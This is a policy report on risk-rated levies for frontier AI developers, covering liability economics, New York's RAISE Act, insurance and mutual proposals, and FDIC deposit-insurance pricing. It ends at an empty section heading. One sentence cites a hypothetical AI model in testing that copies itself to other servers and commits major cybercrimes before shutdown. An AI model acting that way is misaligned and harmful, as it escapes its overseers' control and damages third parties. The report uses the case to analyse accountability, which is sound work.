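# Risk-Rated Levies on AI Developers

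## What is a risk-rated levy, and why charge AI developers one?

A risk-rated levy is a compulsory charge whose size depends on how risky the payer's conduct is. An AI levy would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would pay less if an independent check found its safety practices good, and more if it found them poor. The idea comes from insurance, where banks, employers and nuclear reactor operators already pay according to their risk.

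The charge has three parts:

levy = exposure base × standard rate × modifier

The exposure base measures how much of the activity the payer does. For an employer it might be payroll, and for an AI developer it might be training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or spending on training. The standard rate is the same for everyone. The modifier adjusts the levy for each payer's risk. It is 1 for a developer of ordinary risk, lower for a safer one and higher for a more dangerous one.

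In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each spend $2 billion on training. The rate is 2%, so the standard charge is $40 million each. Inspectors give A a modifier of 0.6 and B a modifier of 1.5, so A pays $24 million and B pays $60 million.

The $36 million gap is the incentive, since B could save that much by working as safely as A. The average charge, $42 million here, is a tax on training models at all, so even A would pay twice as much if it trained twice as much. A government can set the gap and the average separately, for instance by keeping the rate low and the modifiers far apart. Giving every developer a modifier of 1 would create a flat levy, which may grow with a developer's size but ignores how carefully it works. It is unclear whether saving $36 million would change how a company that spends billions works.

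Economists who study accidents distinguish between activity levels and care levels. A driver's activity level is how many miles they drive, and their care level is how cautiously they drive. For an AI developer, activity is roughly the number and size of its training runs. Care includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. The levy's exposure base charges for activity, and the modifier adjusts that charge according to care.

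### Why liability may not be enough

Courts already make people pay for harm they cause, so the fact that AI could do damage is not enough to justify a levy. In the simplest theory, liability is sufficient. Suppose a firm spends e on care, the probability of an accident is p(e), and an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is e + p(e)h. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, so the firm bears exactly that cost and chooses the right amount of both care and activity.

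Under negligence, the more common rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a firm that meets this standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity.

The theory breaks down further when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on safety. In the formula, the firm's assets take the place of h. If the assets are a tenth of the possible harm, the firm counts each dollar of harm avoided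 as ten cents.

A charge collected in advance avoids much of this problem, because expected harm is far smaller than actual harm when accidents are rare. In an example from Shavell's survey, a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could not pay the full damages, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, which is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000.

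A developer's incentive to make its products safe also depends on who gets hurt. Customers who learn that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or go elsewhere, which pushes its maker towards safety whatever the courts do. Victims who bought nothing from the developer cannot apply this pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of an AI model that is still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. For harms of this kind, the incentive has to come mainly from liability, which works badly if victims cannot trace the damage to its source.

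After a large enough disaster, the government will probably help the victims or rescue an important industry, and it cannot credibly promise beforehand that it won't. Firms therefore get a kind of free insurance at the taxpayer's expense. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". A levy would charge firms for that protection. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that even the government could not pay after an existential catastrophe. For that class of risk, a financial incentive can work only if it applies before the event.

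To test how far AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, considered whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Many startups could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that other problems were at least as serious: the race for market share, safety research whose benefits spread to rivals, and overconfident founders. The analysis used company finances from mid-2025, and the leading startups are much richer now. The judgment-proof argument is therefore strongest for small developers and for disasters costing far more than $20 billion. The arguments from outsiders and from government rescue apply to rich developers too.

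### What the charge should equal

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, equals the harm that an activity imposes on others. Under a risk-rated levy, this principle means that a safety step should cut the charge by the amount of harm it avoids on average.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disaster would cost outsiders $10 billion. For $5 million, a developer can do extra testing that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.9%, which reduces the expected harm by $10 million. If the levy also falls by $10 million, the developer does the testing and comes out $5 million ahead. If the levy falls by only $3 million, the developer skips the testing, even though society would gain from it. Too large a discount is also a mistake, because a developer offered a $30 million discount would spend $25 million on a step that reduces expected harm by only $10 million.

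By the same arithmetic, the $36 million gap between A's and B's levies is the right size if B's practice makes the $10 billion disaster 0.36 percentage points more likely each year than A's does. Nobody can measure AI risk that precisely, so any real table of modifiers would follow this principle only roughly.

It would still be better than having no modifier, at least if the rating tracks risk at all. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, shows why. Let x be the level of activity, b(x) the firm's benefit from it, e its spending on precautions per unit of activity, and y(e) the expected harm per unit. Under a tax of t per unit, the firm maximizes

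b(x) − (t + e)x

Precautions only add to the firm's costs here, so it takes none. The tax limits activity to a sensible level given that lack of precautions, but the activity is still more dangerous than it needs to be. If the tax instead varies with precautions and equals y(e), the firm maximizes b(x) − (y(e) + e)x, which is the model's measure of social welfare. It then adds precautions until the last dollar spent avoids just one dollar of expected harm.

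The US government used to charge nuclear operators for indemnity without applying a modifier. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout points out that this could have encouraged care only in choosing how large a plant to build.

In Shavell's model, a government that can use both liability and a tax should apply liability in full and use the tax only for the expected harm that liability doesn't cover. If victims manage to sue 70% of the time, the best tax is the other 30% of expected harm. Liability comes first because a court has to measure only the damage that has happened, while a tax authority has to estimate damage in advance for every payer. Shavell guessed that taxes suit air pollution, where a given discharge does much the same harm whoever releases it, and that liability is better for oil spills and crane accidents, where much depends on each operator's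 precautions.

AI development looks more like running oil tankers than like emitting smoke, which counts against a flat levy. It counts less against a risk-rated levy, because the model assumes that a tax cannot reflect precautions, and a risk-rated levy uses a modifier to reflect them. The model also leaves out firms that cannot pay. Even so, the sensible reading is that a levy should supplement liability, with developers still facing lawsuits.

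Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on AI can correct harmful behaviour, redistribute gains and losses, and pay for oversight. A flat levy could do the last two, but correcting how carefully developers work requires a modifier. Faivre and Cen see it as an advantage that taxes can act on measurable quantities, such as electricity use, without setting technical requirements for AI systems. A risk-rated levy gives up part of that advantage because somebody has to decide what good safety practice is.

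### Rating by record or by practice

The two main ways to set a modifier are experience rating and practice rating. Experience rating uses the payer's record of losses, as when a car insurer raises a driver's premium after a crash. Practice rating, which insurers call schedule rating, uses the safety measures an inspector finds in place. Nuclear insurers, for example, adjust premiums using an engineering rating of each plant.

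Experience rating measures harm directly, so it needs no theory of what prevents harm. It suits employers with large workforces, who have enough injuries each year for their records to be informative. For rare disasters, the record is nearly empty. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 300 chance. After ten years, the more dangerous developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 97% for the safer one. An inspector could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean decade about which developer was which, although one is three times as dangerous. Their records would differ only after a disaster had happened.

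Insurers that cover catastrophes have the same difficulty. Trout notes that claims data accumulate too slowly for them to wait, so they have reason to put more effort into preventing losses. A levy aimed at AI disasters would likewise have to be based mostly on developers' safety practices. How well it works would then depend on whether the measures that inspectors reward reduce risk, which a developer's clean record cannot show.

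### Levies, premiums, fines and tax credits

Most AI proposals that resemble a risk-rated levy are insurance mandates or tax credits. Developer B's $60 million can illustrate how their effects differ.

The $60 million levy differs from an insurance premium because it buys no cover. An insurer would pay some of B's damages after an accident, but under the levy B remains liable for everything. Unlike a fine, the levy applies whether or not B has broken a rule. A fine gives a developer that just meets the rule no financial reason to do better, whereas a levy keeps falling as the developer's safety practices improve. With a tax credit, the government would reduce B's tax bill in return for spending on safety, whether or not the spending made anything safer, and a developer that spent nothing would pay no more than it does today. A credit also makes AI development cheaper, while a levy makes it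 more expensive.

The categories can overlap. In 2024, Trout proposed a mandatory, risk-priced fee that would buy a government indemnity. That makes the fee a premium, but Trout also describes the programme as a Pigouvian tax.

Whether the payment buys cover matters because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Moral hazard tends to grow with the amount of cover. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured client takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and prices the policy accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe it, care usually falls short. An insurer can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may have no idea how well the plant trains its operators. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that forcing firms to insure tends to improve care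 when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot.

This difference favours the levy because AI safety practice is likely to be hard to observe. If the inspectors are so poor that their modifiers are meaningless, a levy amounts to a badly aimed tax on activity, but developers still have their own assets at stake in court. An insurance scheme with equally poor inspectors could leave developers less careful than they would have been with no insurance. The levy's advantage shrinks, however, if the government puts the revenue into a disaster fund, because developers might then expect the fund to pay in their place, and some of the moral hazard would return.

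## Which such charges have been proposed or enacted for AI developers?

New York has passed a law that charges large AI developers, but the charge does not depend on how safely they work. Researchers have proposed charges that would reward safer work, most of which are forms of insurance. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Who sets the charge | What it falls on | What lowers it | Where the money goes |
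|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York assessment (law) | State financial regulator | Large frontier developers, in "pro rata" shares | Nothing related to safety | The state office that runs the law |
| AI Disaster Insurance Program | Government agency, using a survey of experts | Each large training run | Lower estimated risk | Safety research and other public programmes |
| Catastrophe insurance mandate | Insurer | Cover of about $2 billion or more | Lower risk, in the insurer's judgment | Claims and the insurer's costs |
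| Developers' mutual | Insurer that the developers own | Each member's activity | A better risk profile | Claims, safety research and refunds |
| Shared residual liability | Courts, after a disaster | Damages that another developer cannot pay | Preventing disasters at any developer | Victims |
| Safety tax credit | Legislature | Tax that the developer already owes | Spending on safety | Stays with the developer |

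### New York's assessment

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments in Senate Bill 8828 align the act with a similar California law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

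The charge falls on "large frontier developers". The bill, published by the New York State Senate, defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays its share of that office's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026.

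The bill requires the department to assess developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the act. It does not define what the shares are proportional to. The department could divide the cost by revenue, by computing power or equally, and the office can settle the question by making rules. The assessment is a flat levy because the wording does not take safety into account. If the office cost $20 million a year and the shares followed revenue, a developer with four times its rival's revenue would pay four times as much, even if it were much safer.

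The legislature could make the charge risk-rated by multiplying each developer's share by a modifier. Since the total has to match the office's costs, any discount for a safe developer would raise other developers' bills by the same amount. The amounts would be small for companies that spend billions on training. Ten developers sharing a $20 million budget would pay an average of $2 million each. The department probably could not add modifiers on its own, because "pro rata" usually refers to size and the act ties the charge to administrative costs.

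The act gives the office much of the information needed for a rating. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

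For now, the financial incentive comes from fines. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing reports, misleading statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that writes a more demanding framework gains nothing under these rules and takes on more promises it could be fined for breaking. A discount for strong, verified commitments would give developers a reason to write more demanding frameworks.

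### A fee on each training run

The proposal closest to a risk-rated levy is the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which Trout set out in 2024. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would indemnify the developer against disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

Trout measures size by "effective compute", which is the number of computing operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the algorithms use them. If better algorithms let a developer get the same results from half as many operations, the multiplier would double and the training run would count as the same size. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations isn't adjusted for efficiency, so developers may be able to build increasingly capable models without crossing it.

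The fee would also depend on risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely those disasters are in a survey that pays for honest answers. The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer could train a new frontier model only if it had taken part in the latest survey, and regular participants might get a small discount.

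It is less clear how far a developer could lower its fee through its own precautions. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. Two developers that used the same amount of compute would get the same estimate, even if one took more precautions. If one of them found a way to make such models safer, both fees would fall. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which suggests that the survey would cover particular developers as well. The experts would then need to know a good deal about each company's internal practices. Without questions about particular developers, the programme would mostly charge for activity, at a rate that moved with the industry's average risk.

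Trout presents the fee as an alternative to a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to use punitive damages to deter uninsurable disasters. Under Weil's proposal, if an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the harm and also for the larger risk it had taken. Trout objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that small accidents revealing the larger risk may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would vary widely. Developers might then decide that it was safer to invest in lawyers than in precautions. A fee is easier to plan for because a developer knows it before training begins. The underlying estimate may be no more accurate, though, since both approaches need someone to guess the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

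Trout thinks the programme would need accompanying laws that make developers alone liable for these disasters, whether or not they were negligent, so that responsibility rests with a few companies that know the technology. The programme should also expire on a set date or shift more of the risk to developers over time, as US programmes for nuclear and terrorism losses do.

### Returning the money to safety research

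Trout recommends using some of the revenue for safety research, which developers have reason to underfund because their rivals benefit from the results. The government would match developers' own contributions to research projects under a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. If the developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

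The government pays the difference between this total and what the developers gave.

Suppose a project costs $9 million and would be worth $4 million to each of three developers, perhaps because it would lower their fees. The project is worth doing because the developers would gain $12 million in total, but none of them would spend $9 million to gain $4 million. With matching, each can contribute $1 million. The formula gives (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, so the government adds $6 million and the project goes ahead. If one developer contributed $3 million alone, the formula would give (√3)² = 3, and the government would add nothing. The match favours research that several developers want over research that helps only one.

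The square roots are there to make developers fund the right amount. Let Vᵢ(F) be the value to developer i of a project with total funding F, and let S be the sum of the square roots of all the contributions, so that F = S². An extra dollar from developer i raises the total by S/√cᵢ dollars. The developer keeps contributing until that dollar brings it exactly one dollar of benefit:

Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

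The right-hand sides for all the developers add up to S/S, or 1. The last dollar spent on the project is therefore worth one dollar to the developers as a group, which is the standard condition for funding a shared good efficiently.

The calculation counts only what the research is worth to developers. It reflects public safety only because the fee and liability make danger expensive for them. If the fee understates the risk, developers will undervalue safety research and the match will be too small.

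Matching can also be expensive. The government pays two-thirds of the total with three equal contributors and 90% with ten. If fee revenue runs short, it has to shrink the match or find other money. Developers could also cheat. A developer that secretly routed $3 million through three subsidiaries would collect the same $6 million as three real contributors, and several developers could agree to support each other's projects just to draw the subsidy. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against both, and that the method needs more testing.

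### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

In 2025, Trout proposed that the government require only the few developers at the frontier to insure against specific catastrophes, and let insurers set the price. These developers would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Policies could not exclude harms that insurers usually avoid, such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, failures of critical infrastructure, and widespread damage from AI agents. Insurers would need high financial strength ratings. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

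Trout contrasts this with a broader mandate that would require many AI developers and users to carry perhaps $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell these policies but would do little to assess each customer. They could start with rough prices and correct them as claims came in. That approach would be too risky for an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few companies.

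The same large sums may put insurers off. After talking to people in the industry, Trout estimated that a few insurers might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for roughly 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. They would probably refuse to cover well over $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. A $2 billion policy at 6% to 10% would cost $120 million to $200 million, far more than the $24 million and $60 million levies on developers A and B in the earlier example.

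However, premiums reward care only if insurers can identify careful developers and charge them less. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price each developer's technology and may instead rely on things that are easy to check, such as the scale of its operations. Premiums would then discourage activity more than carelessness. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, but that condition would work like a rule, with no reward for doing more than it requires.

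Supporters of compulsory insurance also think insurers would scrutinise developers honestly. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, for example, favours insurers over auditors hired by developers, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk.

If ordinary insurers refused to sell the cover, Trout would have the government push for one of two replacements. Developers could form a mutual insurer, or the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks the normal market will not take. Trout expects an association to charge more than a mutual and invest less in preventing losses, and would use the threat of one to persuade developers to form a mutual.

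### A mutual owned by the developers

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a possible mutual, a non-profit body through which AI companies would insure one another. Members would pay premiums based on their risk profiles and activity levels, and no single member would control the board. They would agree on good practice, fund shared safety research and put pressure on careless members, because they would have to help pay for those members' accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) also proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents.

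A mutual is a levy only if membership is compulsory. The developers with the worst practices would face the highest premiums, so they would have the strongest reason to stay out. In the 2026 scheme, the government would first endorse the idea, then consider compulsory insurance if developers failed to organize themselves. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law, although it would not let the mutual exclude AI companies arbitrarily.

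Refunds could also weaken the incentive. Mutuals return surplus money to their members, and an insurer against rare disasters will have a surplus in most years. Suppose A and B belong to a mutual and pay premiums of $24 million and $60 million. There are no claims, and the mutual spends $14 million on running costs. If it returns the other $70 million in proportion to premiums, A gets back $20 million and B gets $50 million. B has then paid only $6 million more than A for its worse practices, instead of $36 million. A new mutual would need to keep most of its income for years to build up reserves, which would delay the problem. It could also share refunds equally or spend the surplus on safety research. Trout's earlier matching scheme avoids the problem because a research grant does not depend on how much a developer has paid in fees.

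All three people behind the September proposal have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Kvist is its chief executive. Trout, who also works there, proposed the government programme and finished the research for the 2025 mandate before joining. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, explains that the company develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risk. The company would probably gain from a rule requiring developers to buy insurance. Their arguments may still be right, but their optimism about insurers should be checked against outside views. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff have argued that insurers are unlikely to price cover in ways that make AI companies safer. Trout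 agrees that insurance will not do this without help from public policy.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists a mutual as an option, alongside government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

### Sharing the bill after a disaster

Other schemes would make developers liable for damage that others in the industry cause, without charging each company according to its safety practices. Under the legal scholar Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if one frontier developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $30 billion, the others would have to cover the remaining $70 billion.

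A summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives two main reasons for doing this: more money would be available for victims, and developers would have a reason to monitor their rivals and cooperate with them on safety. Developers might set up a mutual insurer to protect themselves, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

The company that caused the disaster would lose its $30 billion with or without the scheme, so its incentive to take care would change little. The new pressure would have to come from its rivals. If they had no right to inspect the company or make it change, they could do little, and careful developers would be exposed to a careless one's mistakes. A mutual would help because it could demand inspections and charge the careless developer more before anything went wrong.

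*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes dividing losses among three layers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the most extreme events. Precedents include nuclear power and terrorism insurance. Unlike this pool, Trout's mutual would concentrate on catastrophes and leave everyday losses to the ordinary market.

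In any such scheme, a developer's incentives depend on how each layer collects its money. A pool that charged every member the same rate would have the weakness Trout sees in the US oil spill fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout considers this kind of compensation fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The federal layer would need risk-based charges for the same reason, as in Trout's 2024 programme.

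### Tax credits and corrective taxes

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for AI safety and security research. At a rate of 20%, for example, a company that spent $50 million on qualifying research would owe $10 million less in tax. If it had no taxable profits, it would get nothing that year unless the government paid the credit in cash.

Credits are politically attractive because they raise nobody's tax bill and don't require anyone to estimate how dangerous a developer is. But because they are based on spending, a developer that fixed a serious weakness for $1 million would receive a fiftieth of what another received for $50 million of fruitless research. Credits would also subsidize some work that companies would do anyway. As Trout and colleagues note, techniques for making AI systems follow their users' intentions helped make ChatGPT a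 commercial success. A tax authority would have to decide whether such work was safety research or ordinary product development.

In *Racing to Safety*, the law scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose both corrective taxes and credits. If every developer owed a tax on its training runs and could reduce it through safety work, a careless developer would pay more than it does today. This could come close to a risk-rated levy, but it would be one only if the reduction depended on an independent check of the developer's practices. If the reduction depended on receipts for safety spending, a developer that spent wastefully could still earn the largest discount.

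The most demanding proposal is "apocalypse insurance", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2023. Developers would pay premiums based on their behaviour and high enough to make reckless development unaffordable. Soares did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

If each human life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of roughly $80 quadrillion. A developer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing those deaths in a given year would owe $80 billion for that year, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would owe $80 million. The first charge would stop nearly any company from training a model, and the second is not much more than B's $60 million levy. Whoever estimated the risk would therefore decide which companies could build frontier AI.

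## What happened when banks began to pay for deposit insurance by risk?

Since 1993, US banks have paid more for deposit insurance if the government considers them riskier. Every insured bank has to pay, and the price depends partly on a confidential inspection, which makes this the closest precedent for a risk-rated levy on AI developers.

When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays each depositor up to a limit of at least $250,000. The insurance is meant to give people confidence in banks and prevent runs, in which depositors rush to take out their money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deposit Insurance and the Failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. Banks pay the premiums, but the insurance protects their depositors, and the owners of a failed bank can still lose everything they invested. In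 that respect the premiums resemble a levy, although banks also benefit because insured depositors will lend to them at low interest rates.

### Why a flat premium rewards risk

Insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money. Suppose a bank has $92 million of insured deposits and $8 million from its owners. It can buy safe assets worth $100 million, or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with $120 million or $76 million. The gamble is worth only $98 million on average. But the owners keep $28 million if it succeeds and lose only their $8 million if it fails, so they end up with $14 million on average. The insurer has an even chance of paying $16 million.

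Under a flat premium, the owners are better off gambling. If the insurer charged an extra $8 million for the gamble to cover its expected loss, the owners would be left with $6 million on average and would prefer the safe assets. An analysis published by Tax Notes points out that even under a flat premium, uninsured lenders, owners with a lot to lose and government supervisors all limit risk-taking at real banks.

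The economist Robert Merton worked out what a fair premium would be in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977). If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits when the deposits fall due, the insurer pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing. A put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price, pays out in the same way, so the formula for pricing options also prices the insurance. Let V be the value of the bank's assets today, D the present value of its deposits, and σ the volatility of the assets, which is roughly the size of a typical percentage change in their value over a year. The fair premium for one year, per dollar of deposits, is

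g = N(−d₂) − (V/D) × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²/2]/σ, d₂ = d₁ − σ, and N is the cumulative normal distribution.

For a bank with $100 million of assets and $92 million of deposits, a volatility of 5% gives a premium of about 10 cents per $100 of deposits, while a volatility of 10% gives about $1.18. If the owners of the more volatile bank doubled their stake to $16 million, leaving $84 million of deposits, the premium would fall to about 18 cents. An insurer can estimate the owners' stake from the bank's accounts. Volatility is harder to observe, and a small error in estimating it can make the premium several times too high or too low.

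*Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992), by Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor, considers what happens when banks know their own risk and the insurer does not. The insurer might offer a low premium to banks that agree to hold a lot of capital (money from their owners) and a high premium to the rest, hoping that safe and risky banks will sort themselves. This can fail in a competitive industry, where banks earn no profit beyond the normal return, so a risky bank gains nothing by honestly paying its own fair price. If it chooses the contract meant for safe banks, it gets insurance worth more than it pays for.

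The government could limit competition, so that banks have profits they are afraid to lose, or it could accept that some banks will pay too little. It could also send inspectors to find out how risky each bank is, a method the US system relies on heavily.

### Examiners and the first price table

Bank examiners use a rating system called CAMELS, after the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), then give the bank an overall score that need not be the average. The examiners come from the bank's main federal supervisor, often together with a state agency. The FDIC therefore sets many premiums using ratings another agency has assigned.

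For its first six decades, the FDIC had to charge every bank the same rate. The original rate was about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, and rebates often reduced it. The 8.3-cent rate is close to the fair premium for the less volatile bank in the example above and about a fourteenth of the fair premium for the more volatile one. In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress passed a law requiring premiums to reflect risk.

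*A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), written by agency staff, explains that the FDIC designed the new system to combine examiners' ratings with capital ratios. Examiners learn things that aren't in a bank's accounts, while a capital ratio gives a weak bank a clear way to reduce its bill. The two measures together sorted banks into nine classes. The table shows each class's annual rate in basis points (one basis point is one cent per $100) and the share of its banks that failed within five years. The failure rates use data from 1985 to 2000, so they include banks that the FDIC classified in hindsight.

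| Capital | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 points; 0.77% failed | 26 points; 2.67% failed | 29 points; 6.78% failed |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 points; 2.03% failed | 29 points; 5.51% failed | 30 points; 14.43% failed |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 points; 2.30% failed | 30 points; 7.10% failed | 31 points; 28.84% failed |

The risk classes sorted banks well, but the premiums barely reflected the differences. Banks in the worst class were about 37 times as likely to fail as those in the best, yet they paid only about a third more. The FDIC had practical reasons for this. Its fund was depleted and most banks were in the best class, so it could not raise enough money without charging those banks a high rate. It also worried that charging weak banks a fair premium would push them into failure, leaving it to pay their depositors.

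### Ten years at zero

By 1996 the insurance funds had reached their legal target of 1.25% of insured deposits. Congress then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks as long as the funds stayed at or above the target. Roughly 95% of banks paid nothing for about ten years.

The gap in premiums between the best and worst classes grew from 8 basis points to 27 during this period, so banks still had a reason to stay in the best class. But within that class, a cautious bank and a fairly reckless one both paid zero, and both could grow without paying more. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion of deposits and had never paid a premium.

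A levy on AI developers could have the same problem if the law tied it to a disaster fund with a fixed target. Once the fund reached that target, politicians would be under pressure to stop charging the developers that looked safe, which might be nearly all of them. New York's assessment has a related limit, since it can raise only what the state office costs to run.

### Repricing after 2006

Congress lifted the ban in 2006. From 2007 the FDIC used four risk categories instead of nine. It charged banks in the best category 5 to 7 basis points, and those in the other three 10, 28 and 43. To set small banks' rates within the best category, it fitted a statistical model to data from 1984 to 2005. The model estimated how likely examiners were to downgrade a bank within a year, because there had been too few recent failures to predict failures directly. The FDIC left the money banks set aside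 for bad loans out of the model, to avoid rewarding banks for setting aside too little.

The financial crisis soon tested these categories. Among banks in the best category between 2007 and 2012, 0.51% of the quarter charged the lowest rates failed within five years, compared with 4.57% of the quarter charged the highest. In the worst category, 60.6% failed. Again, the ratings put banks in roughly the right order, and rates varied much less than risk did. The FDIC had deliberately set the higher rates well below what past failures would have justified.

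Timing was another weakness. As losses grew, the FDIC raised rates for the best category to between 12 and 16 basis points in 2009, when many banks could least afford it. It also found that CAMELS scores and credit ratings had often been too slow to reflect trouble at large banks.

In 2011 the FDIC introduced a scorecard for large banks that was meant to charge for risks when banks took them, before they led to losses. One part of the scorecard combines CAMELS scores with measures of how well the bank would withstand stress. Another estimates how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC converts the combined score into a rate, which it has limited discretion to adjust. In 2016 it introduced a similar forward-looking method for small banks, based on their probability of failing within three years.

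Garnett and colleagues report how well the small-bank method would have worked in the past, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect ranking of banks by risk and 0 is no better than chance. For predictions made at the end of 2006, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. For 2010, the scores were 0.94 and 0.97. The old method did worst just before the crisis, when a warning would have been most useful. The new method had an advantage in this test because the FDIC had built it using many of the same failures.

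### What a safe and a risky bank pay now

The rates that took effect in 2023 start at 5 to 32 basis points, according to a schedule from the FDIC (2024). Large banks can reduce their rate by issuing long-term unsecured debt, whose holders would lose money before the FDIC did. They pay up to 10 points more if they depend heavily on deposits bought through brokers. After these adjustments, large banks pay between 2.5 and 42 points.

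The exposure base is roughly a bank's total assets minus its owners' capital, so a bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital pays on $90 billion. Before adjustments, the safest possible bank would pay 0.05% of that, or $45 million a year, and the riskiest would pay 0.32%, or $288 million. If each earned 1% on its assets before paying, the premium would take 4.5% of the safe bank's earnings and about 29% of the risky bank's.

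Recent changes have moved the average charge without changing this $243 million gap. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) raised every starting rate by 2 basis points. In June 2026 the agency proposed cutting them by 1 basis point for large banks and 2 for small ones. *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that it did so because the insurance fund is in good health. Under that proposal the two banks would pay $36 million and $279 million. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would also give large banks a discount for being prepared for an orderly closure, a small example of practice rating.

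### Did banks take less risk?

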